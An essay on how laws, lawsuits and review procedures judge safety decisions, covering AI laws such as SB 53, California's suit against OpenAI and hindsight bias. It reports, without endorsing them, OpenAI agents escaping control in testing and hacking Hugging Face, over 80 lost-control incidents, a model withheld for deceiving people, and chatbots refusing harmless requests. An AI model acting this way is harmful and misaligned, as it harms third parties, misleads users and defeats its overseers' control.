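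Withholding a model is weak evidence of whether a company is frightened or seeking publicity, because it is about as likely in either case. Other actions are stronger evidence. A company that wants attention has little reason to cancel a launch over evidence that its product deceives people, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, though it might still hope to look responsible. It also has little reason to let outsiders publish that its safety argument is inadequate, as Anthropic did with METR.

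Crootof called this the pretext problem. As a partial remedy, she suggested that developers who withhold a model publish what it can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can compare the danger with the commercial benefit of secrecy. She also pointed out that a developer can release a model later but can never take it back, which favours waiting when the danger is unclear. As she acknowledged, the same argument could justify waiting forever. A developer is easier to believe if it states in advance what evidence would end the wait, as Anthropic did for ASL-3.

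## What AI laws and courts review, and the effect on safety budgets

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish how they decide whether a model is dangerous and what they will do if it is. Like a prudence review, the law mostly concerns what a company planned and did, whether or not anyone was harmed, while most lawsuits begin only after something has gone wrong. Both the law and lawsuits can penalize a developer for too little caution, but not for too much.

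### Laws that hold developers to their own plans

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that have yearly revenue above $500 million and use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk, which safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. If a company doesn't follow its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, even if no harm resulted.

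SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. A developer breaks the law if it promises outside tests of every model and skips one, but not if it never promised them. This gives companies a reason to promise little and to treat extra safeguards as voluntary. They can also weaken their safety frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. This test is ex ante, so a developer that had good reason to call a model safe does not break the rule just because the model later causes a disaster.

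A company can break SB 53 without hurting anyone. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control over its models.

The rules on reporting incidents depend more on results. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Amendments had narrowed several kinds of incident to those that actually do harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without hurting anyone, and the law did not cover the attack. The law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, has called that a mistake, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law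 didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Near misses are some of the best evidence a regulator can get before a disaster, so leaving them out defeats part of the law's purpose. A federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would not require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and follow them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version lets the state's financial regulator write detailed rules. It also cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and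 $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

These fines are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and the leading developers earn far more. A company that could save $10 million by dropping a promised safeguard would have to expect at least ten such penalties before the fines alone outweighed the savings, though bad publicity may worry it more.

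The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Officials can therefore ask whether the safeguards were adequate, as well as whether the company kept its promises. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they decide in advance how much risk they will accept. From August 2026, the Act as adopted in 2024 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. But *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports doubts about whether regulators have the resources to enforce the Act.

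A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 quotes a warning that early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but that waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a response to this dilemma, because it lets companies choose their safeguards but makes them disclose the evidence behind them. California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. State legislators then moved away from liability and towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over that bill, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

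### What liability does to a developer's calculation

Courts can hold a company liable for harm in two main ways. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, which Learned Hand's formula was meant to define. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful.

The difference matters when courts are prone to hindsight. Suppose the earlier precaution, which cuts the chance of a 1 billion loss from 5% to 1%, costs 45 million. It saves 40 million on average, so it isn't quite worth buying. A developer under strict liability expects to pay 50 million without it and 55 million with it (45 million plus 1% of 1 billion), so it correctly leaves the precaution out.

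Under negligence, a court that estimated the risk accurately would not blame the developer for omitting the precaution. But suppose that after a disaster the court would put the original risk at 10% and think the precaution could have removed four fifths of it. The precaution would then seem to have been worth 80 million, and the court would find the developer careless. A developer that expects this spends the 45 million on the precaution to avoid 50 million in expected damages. Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment suggests that such misjudgements are a real danger.

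Strict liability avoids this problem because the court doesn't have to decide what was foreseeable. However, it fails when a company cannot pay for the harm. If the developer has only 200 million to lose, its expected loss without any precaution is 10 million. Taking the original 10 million precaution would raise its total expected cost to 12 million, so it would refuse, even though the precaution would save the public 40 million. The harm from the worst possible AI accidents would exceed any company's assets, so liability alone is a poor guide to how much to spend on preventing them.

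The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, takes a mostly ex ante approach. A plaintiff claiming that an AI product's design was defective would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks "at the time of sale or distribution", according to the text on congress.wiki. A separate clause covers designs that are "manifestly unreasonable". *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, attacked the bill as a setback for American AI and the economy.

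A newer proposal is the SAFE AI Act. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists the act as one of three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, none of them law. The act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company like Hugging Face, which never agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests, is an obvious example. If it had to prove only that the model did the damage, the clause would work like strict liability. If it also had to prove that the developer was careless, the problem of hindsight would return.

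In Europe, by contrast, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that liability for severe harm would attach consequences to a developer's other legal duties. That is a prediction, though a plausible one given how small the American fines are.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

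On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that endangers the community. The complaint says OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", according to AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

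A bad result prompted the investigation, but the allegations are about OpenAI's conduct beforehand. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. To test that fairly, a court would have to examine what OpenAI knew before July. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. Any of those incidents that happened before the attack would be evidence that OpenAI had been warned.

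OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but a weak answer to the charge that the harm was foreseeable, because if the whole industry knew that agents could escape, OpenAI had more reason to expect it.

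The state is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could instead count, for example, the number of people a false statement misled, and reach a much larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to change the practices and give up any profits from them, which could cost far more than the penalties.

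Other states have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. Florida's claims include negligence and strict liability, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The CLAIM Act, a federal proposal, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

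### Whether anyone reviews excessive caution

None of these laws or lawsuits would penalise a developer because a safeguard proved unnecessary. The California legislature wrote that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but SB 53 sets no penalty for taking more care than that. The act protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, but gives no similar protection to an engineer who says the company is wasting money on tests.

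Federal officials do review whether state AI rules are too cautious. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order is not directed at safeguards that companies choose for themselves, and no public body appears to have the job of deciding whether those are excessive.

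This is less of a gap than it would be for an electricity monopoly, because customers can switch to a competitor if a chatbot refuses too many harmless requests, and investors can complain about a delayed launch. In the blame model, f, the penalty for a precaution that wasn't needed, comes mainly from the market. It could easily be larger than any penalty a state imposes for too little caution, because a company loses sales every day it is too careful but faces a lawsuit only if something goes wrong or somebody catches it breaking its promises.

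Market pressure can't separate useful safeguards from useless ones, because customers notice a refusal or a delay but most cannot judge whether it reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

### How much would be worth spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies the same reasoning as the cost test to try to calculate how much society as a whole should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. American agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million in safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American economic output per person (about $85,000).

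In Jones's model, people can spend part of their income on safety during a dangerous period, at the end of which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Let r be the risk with no spending, φ the share of it that money can remove, and ξ the fraction of that share that one full year of GDP would remove. If total spending equals z years of GDP, his formula for the remaining risk comes to

r × (1 − φ) + r × φ × (1 − ξ)^z.

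Each additional year's worth of GDP spent therefore removes less risk than the one before. The baseline assumes a 1% risk, half of which can be removed, and that spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total. It also assumes that the dangerous period lasts ten years, and it gives no weight to future generations. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP each year |
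|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year of GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 |

He also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. In 33% of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the best amount was zero in only 13% of the simulations.

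These figures look too high for the model's own assumptions. At the baseline, spending a year of GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That reduction is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million a life but costs about $85,000. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best level of spending under the cost test would be zero. The paper seems to mix its units. It measures spending against income over the whole ten-year period but measures the value of life in single years of income, which makes the benefit about ten times too large compared with the cost.

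With matching units and the other baseline assumptions, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk is above about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the best amount is roughly 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so his case for heavy spending still holds if they are right. But that case depends much more on the size of the risk than it appears to in his published results. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could accept the rest of the baseline and still reject the spending.

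The least certain number is ξ, because nobody has measured how much spending can improve safety. The simulations draw it uniformly from 0 to 0.99, which fairly reflects our ignorance but isn't evidence of its true value. The first spending might also reduce risk much more than the formula allows, if a few cheap measures removed most of the danger.

Jones's benchmark is for society, and a company paying for its own safeguards would choose to spend less.

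### What developers spend

Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right level of spending is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He put his benchmark, 1% of American GDP, at more than $310 billion a year. Developers' safety budgets are surely below that, but he gave no figure for them, and no reliable total exists.

Safety spending is hard to define or add up. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell. Security controls that protect the public from thieves also protect the company's trade secrets. Some of the largest costs never appear in a safety budget, such as the sales a company loses by delaying a model, or the computing power that its filters use. When Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections, it described the extra computing only as "moderate". If one company counted all of this and another counted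 only the salaries of its safety researchers, their totals would not be comparable.

Disclosure laws have not made safety spending public. SB 53 requires transparency reports to include summaries of risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators, but not how much the developer spent.

An announced figure can reveal little about what a company spends on safety. In the best-known public commitment, OpenAI said in July 2023 that it would spend four years using 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. Jan Leike, who helped lead that work, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Leike's account is evidence that the team had less than it needed, but he was a departing critic and gave no figures. OpenAI never published accounts showing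 how much of the 20% it had delivered.

### Whether outside judgement changes the budgets

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack is the clearest documented change. The company said it was isolating its test environments better, tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring, all of which cost money. It reported the failures on 26 August, before Bonta announced his investigation in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported on 24 August that the company had also asked the state to toughen a law it had once opposed. The lawsuit came in November, so it cannot have caused these steps. The attack itself, public criticism or fear of a future investigation could have, and OpenAI's statements do not show which did.

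Companies may support a stricter law because it also binds their competitors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs a developer 10 million and saves it 20 million in expected losses, but delays a launch and so loses it 30 million of business to a rival. A developer that adopted the safeguard alone would lose 20 million. If the law makes the rival adopt it too, neither gains business from the other's delay, and each is 10 million better off. Jones describes the race between AI laboratories as a prisoner's dilemma of this kind, in which each company keeps going because slowing down alone would not stop the others.

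In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety policy to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. The clause is direct evidence that competition can influence a safety policy, but not that OpenAI has ever cut its safety spending in response.

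Governments can also change budgets by ordering the spending. In early December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Companies that comply will spend more on audits, but they could take the money from other safety work, in which case their total safety spending would not rise.

No published measurement isolates the effect of SB 53, the lawsuits or public criticism on safety budgets. Lyon and Mayo could study how disallowed costs affected electricity companies because many companies operated under different commissions and their investments were on record. The United States has only about five frontier AI developers, and the same laws, incidents and competitors affect nearly all of them. Their safety spending is also rising along with their other spending. Even if a developer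 doubled its safety budget, an outsider couldn't tell whether a law, lawsuit or criticism had caused the increase without knowing how the developer's total budget had changed and what it had planned to spend beforehand.

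## Procedures for judging the reasoning instead of the result

Warning people about hindsight did little good in Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment. Organisations and courts have also tried stronger procedures. They have changed the questions reviewers ask, preserved evidence from before the result, or had reviewers judge many decisions at once.

### Process and outcome accountability

People under process accountability have to justify how they reached a decision, while those under outcome accountability answer for how it turned out. Psychologists compare the two by telling people which kind of assessment to expect and then measuring how good their judgements are.

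*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces errors, has no effect or makes them worse. Philip Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, respect the audience without knowing its views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. A parliamentary inquiry after a scandal fails most of these conditions, because the officials decided long ago and can guess what many of the members think.

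*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) lists several benefits of process accountability found in laboratory studies. People who had to justify their methods were less likely to keep investing in a failing course of action, gave better-calibrated probabilities and searched for information more thoroughly. One explanation is that people judged on results become anxious and think rigidly, while people judged on process feel safe as long as they use a defensible method.

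This advantage depends on the task. In three experiments, *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* found that process accountability improved judgement when people could weigh each clue separately, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on another. Assessing flood risk can be the second kind of task, because heavy rain is much more dangerous when the ground is already saturated.

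*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combined nine experiments and found no overall difference in performance between outcome and process accountability. Outcome accountability did better on complex tasks, by 0.48 standard deviations, and process accountability did better on simple ones, by 0.96. These figures are less reliable than they look, because only three experiments were classed as simple and results varied widely among both the simple and the complex experiments. The published table also lists one experiment with nobody in the process group and shows identical numbers of participants for two unrelated experiments.

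One of the nine was a forecasting tournament, which resembles real risk assessment more closely than most laboratory tasks do. Over ten months, volunteers estimated the probabilities of up to 137 world events, such as a North Korean missile test. The organisers judged some volunteers on accuracy and others on their reasoning and effort. The accuracy group's average forecast had an error score about 15% lower than the other group's, and its lead grew during the tournament. But the volunteers in the accuracy group learned their results about three times a month, so they could correct their mistakes. An official guarding against a once-in-a-century flood may never get such feedback.

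### The business judgement rule

Company law goes further than process accountability, because courts usually do not examine the merits of a business decision at all. Under the business judgement rule, they presume that directors acted in the company's interests, as Boise State's *What is the business judgment rule?* explains. Shareholders who sue over a decision that lost money must first overcome this presumption by showing that the directors stood to gain personally, acted in bad faith or failed to inform themselves before deciding.

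Lawyers disagree about how to describe the business judgment rule. According to *The Duty of Care and the Business Judgment Rule*, some think it only raises the standard for liability from negligence to something like gross negligence or recklessness. Others think courts should not review the decision unless one of the rule's conditions is missing.

Judges adopted the rule partly because they distrusted their own hindsight. In *Joy v. North*, a 1982 federal appeal, Judge Ralph Winter observed that a reasoned decision can look like a wild hunch years later. Delaware's Court of Chancery made a similar argument in 2009, when Citigroup shareholders sued the bank's directors over its losses on subprime mortgages. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the court thought it almost impossible to tell in hindsight whether directors had evaluated a risk properly.

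The other main reason is that managers may be too cautious. Truth on the Market's *In Defense of Delaware's Business Judgment Rule* (2011) explains that shareholders can spread their money over many companies, while a manager usually depends on one job. Managers therefore prefer safer ventures than shareholders want, and the threat of lawsuits would make them even more cautious. The argument is much weaker for public safety, because people who live below a dam cannot spread the risk of drowning.

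Under the rule, shareholders will rarely win a case against a board for buying a precaution that proved unnecessary, or for reasonably declining one that proved necessary. However, the rule does not stop injured outsiders from suing the company.

The rule also has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a 1985 case reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care*, Delaware's Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union liable for approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, without reading the contract or commissioning a valuation. The buyer was paying well above the market price, but the court did not accept that as an excuse for a careless process.

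### A record made in advance

Anyone who reviews a decision years later has to find out what people knew at the time, and memory is unreliable. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) explains that people who know how an event turned out find it extremely hard to recall the probability they gave it beforehand. A dated record avoids this problem. In 2007, American intelligence agencies adopted standards that require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives where appropriate. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) reproduces the list. For a precaution, the record also needs to include the cost and the conditions for starting and stopping.

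Suppose a water company worries that a river could flood its treatment works. In September, before the first winter, it writes the following record (the numbers are invented).

| Entry | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Precaution | Rent a temporary flood barrier for up to three winters |
| Cost | £400,000 a winter |
| Possible loss | £20 million if the works flood |
| Probability | 4% a winter without the barrier and 1% with it, because the river rose above the site's wall in 2 of the last 50 winters |
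| Alternative | Sandbags at £50,000 a winter, which would lower the risk only to 3.5% |
| Trigger | Put up the barrier whenever forecasters expect the river to pass 3.5 metres |
| Stopping condition | End the rental if the risk without the barrier falls below 2.7% |

The barrier saves an average of £600,000 a winter (3% of £20 million), which is more than its £400,000 price. It is also a better choice than the sandbags, which save £100,000. The same calculation gives the stopping condition. Because the barrier removes only three quarters of the risk, it no longer pays for itself if the risk without it falls below about 2.7% a winter (75% of 2.7% of £20 million is about £400,000).

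Three winters pass without a flood, and an auditor has to judge £1.2 million of spending with no visible benefit. Even if the 4% was right, the river had an 88% chance of staying below the wall all three times, so the quiet outcome tells her very little. She checks the record instead:

- The river gauge confirms two high winters in 50. But so few events are compatible with a true risk anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, and the company should have said so.
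- Forecasters expected the river to pass 3.5 metres on four occasions, and staff put up the barrier on only three. This was a failure of execution, although the river stayed low.
- After the second winter, engineers found that a new reservoir upstream had cut the risk to 2%. The barrier would then save only £300,000 a winter, but the company rented it again.

The auditor would probably accept the first £800,000, though she would object to the missing range, and she would probably criticise the last £400,000. She should reach the same verdict even if the river had flooded in the third winter and the barrier had saved the works.

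A company that wants a barrier can pick whatever probability makes the barrier look worthwhile. The auditor can test the evidence behind the figure, but she can't know why the company chose it. It helps if the company files a record of its reasons with an outsider and adds later revisions without deleting the original. Otherwise it could write its reasons afterwards, as consultants did for Germany's mask purchases.

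However, a record does little to prevent outcome bias. If the result is not already public, an audit office could ask a second reviewer to rate the decision from the record alone, before learning what happened.

### Scoring many decisions together

A few hundred forecasts can show whether a forecaster's estimates are usually good, although a single winter cannot show whether 4% was a good estimate. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. If an agency makes 200 independent forecasts of 5%, about ten of the events should happen. If only one does, the agency has almost certainly been exaggerating the risk, because with accurate forecasts, one event or none would happen in only about one in 2,500 such sets.

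Scoring many judgments together takes outcomes into account without punishing bad luck. Tetlock and Mellers point out that this protects analysts who were unlucky on one issue and keeps policymakers from relying on analysts who were merely lucky.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be no help in deciding where to put flood barriers. If 5 in 100 sites flood each year, a forecaster who gives every site a 5% chance is calibrated but doesn't identify the sites most at risk. A better forecaster might correctly give 20 sites a 20% chance and the other 80 a 1.25% chance. The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between each forecast and the result (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The first forecaster would score 0.048 on average and the second 0.042.

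Scores of this kind could also interrupt what Tetlock and Mellers call accountability ping-pong. Critics attack an intelligence agency for missing a threat, so it issues warnings on weaker evidence. They then attack it for false alarms, and it becomes more reluctant to warn. The agency trades one kind of error for the other without getting better at telling real threats from imaginary ones. A good scoring system would show when the agency does improve, catching more threats with fewer false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers admit that nobody knows how much improvement is possible.

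Precautions make forecasts harder to score because they can prevent the predicted event. Reviewers can often avoid this problem by scoring forecasts of something the precaution doesn't affect. The water company's barrier protects the works but doesn't stop the river from rising, so an auditor can compare the company's forecasts of river levels with the gauge readings.

Forecasts of very rare dangers are hard to score. If an agency makes 200 forecasts of 0.1%, there is less than a one in five chance that any of the events will happen, even if every forecast is accurate, so an analyst who always predicts that nothing will happen will probably have an excellent record. The best substitute is to score forecasts of more common events that lead up to a disaster, such as pump failures or high water, though a forecaster who predicts these well may still misjudge the disaster itself.

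Organisations can also cheat by inflating their accuracy scores. Tetlock and Mellers imagine managers who do this by adding easy questions or reclassifying errors as "almost right". Outsiders should therefore choose the questions and the scoring rule in advance.

### Paperwork, convention and hidden errors

People can follow a procedure without doing the thinking it is supposed to encourage. Tetlock and Mellers warn of "Potemkin-village facades" of rigour that organisations build to deflect awkward questions. After *Van Gorkom*, for example, a nervous board could protect itself with longer meetings and more outside opinions, whether or not these improved its decisions. California's safety certificates for utilities carry a similar risk.

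Reviewers can detect empty paperwork more easily if they require numerical estimates that can be checked against what later happens. By scoring these estimates, they can identify a company whose work looks careful but is consistently inaccurate. This doesn't help with one-off decisions, and for small precautions, keeping the records may cost more than it is worth.

Reviewers may also prefer conventional choices. In most laboratory studies of process accountability, participants did not know what their evaluators considered a good method, so they had to prepare for any objection. Patil and colleagues point out that employees in real organisations usually do know, and can adopt the accepted method even if it is a bad one. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising professionals, found that accountability can lead managers to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answer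 to, instead of the most accurate information.

Tetlock and Mellers suggest combining process and outcome accountability, so that someone who takes an unpopular position gets credit if it proves right. In the forecasting tournament, people judged individually, with equal weight on process and accuracy, did about as well as those judged on accuracy alone. The combination is less useful for rare disasters, because a dissenter may retire long before it becomes clear who was right. Reviewers could at least be required to examine the best option the organisation rejected.

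Finally, an auditor can mistake a persuasive explanation for good judgement. In the tournament, the volunteers judged on their reasoning wrote the most persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the times they saw one, compared with 8.2% for explanations by the volunteers judged on accuracy. Yet the more persuasive group made less accurate forecasts. Readers who changed their forecasts improved them by about as much whichever group's explanation they had read, so the explanations weren't misleading, but an auditor who judged the two groups by their prose could easily have ranked them wrongly. Checking the evidence directly, as the auditor did with the river gauge, reduces this danger but cannot remove it when an estimate rests mostly on expert opinion.

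### Juries that punish written analysis

A company that writes down its reasoning may also be punished for it in court. For *Corporate Risk Analysis*, the economist Kip Viscusi (2000) gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a set of car-accident cases. These mock jurors awarded punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, more often when the company had systematically weighed risks against costs. This happened even when the analysis was sound and of the kind government regulators use. Companies that placed a higher value on safety faced larger awards, because the jurors used the company's figure as a starting point.

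Real juries have punished companies in similar cases. In 1994 a six-year-old boy in South Carolina died when he was thrown from a Chrysler minivan whose rear door opened in a collision. Chrysler had calculated that a stronger latch would cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents per vehicle, but had not made the change. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. Viscusi argues that jurors in such cases compare the 50 cents with an identifiable death, when they should compare the total cost with the expected benefit.

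The total cost doesn't obviously favour Chrysler, though. Changing the latch on a million vans would have cost $600,000. At the $9.1 million per life that American transport officials later used, even a 7% chance of saving one life would have justified the change. Chrysler thought the latch posed no significant risk, but the jurors may have had good reason to reject its analysis, besides disliking that Chrysler had done one.

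American carmakers carried out detailed safety studies in the 1970s and 1980s, and juries punished them for it. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, argues that these verdicts led carmakers to stop analysing safety. In 2014 General Motors recalled cars with faulty ignition switches after at least 13 deaths. The 315-page report of its investigation mentioned no safety studies of the switch, and the company had told staff to avoid the word "defect". This fits Viscusi's explanation, but a company could also discourage such language because it fears ordinary lawsuits.

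Critics doubt that mock jurors behave like real ones. In *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, Vidmar (2004) examined a wider group of jury experiments by Viscusi and others, with much of that work funded by the oil company Exxon. He objected that the mock trials were very short, favoured the injured side and left out arguments a real defendant would make. Punitive awards are also uncommon. Florida's state courts made about 23 a year between 1989 and 1998, and just over 7% of those (fewer than two a year) concerned defective products.

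A large enough penalty can discourage written analysis even if it is rare. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors, partly because of an analysis of fire risks. In a hypothetical case, a safety study saves a company $2 million through better decisions but raises the chance of a $1 billion award by half a percentage point. The study adds $5 million in expected damages, so the company's lawyers would advise against it.

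A company's records of precautions it considered and rejected are much more useful to someone suing it than records of precautions it bought. Companies therefore have a reason to record their arguments for buying precautions and leave out the alternatives, which would make it hard for a reviewer to tell whether they chose well.

Viscusi proposes a law to stop courts from awarding punitive damages just because a company analysed a risk. Such a law need not keep the analysis secret. Secrecy would be much worse, because injured people and regulators would lose some of the best evidence of what the company knew. But jurors might ignore the new rule. In Viscusi's experiments in *Punitive Damages* (2002), mock jurors did not follow model instructions designed to produce economically efficient awards. Giving the decision to judges might work better, since a sample of state judges in Viscusi's *Jurors,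 Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* made fewer errors about risk than the mock jurors did.
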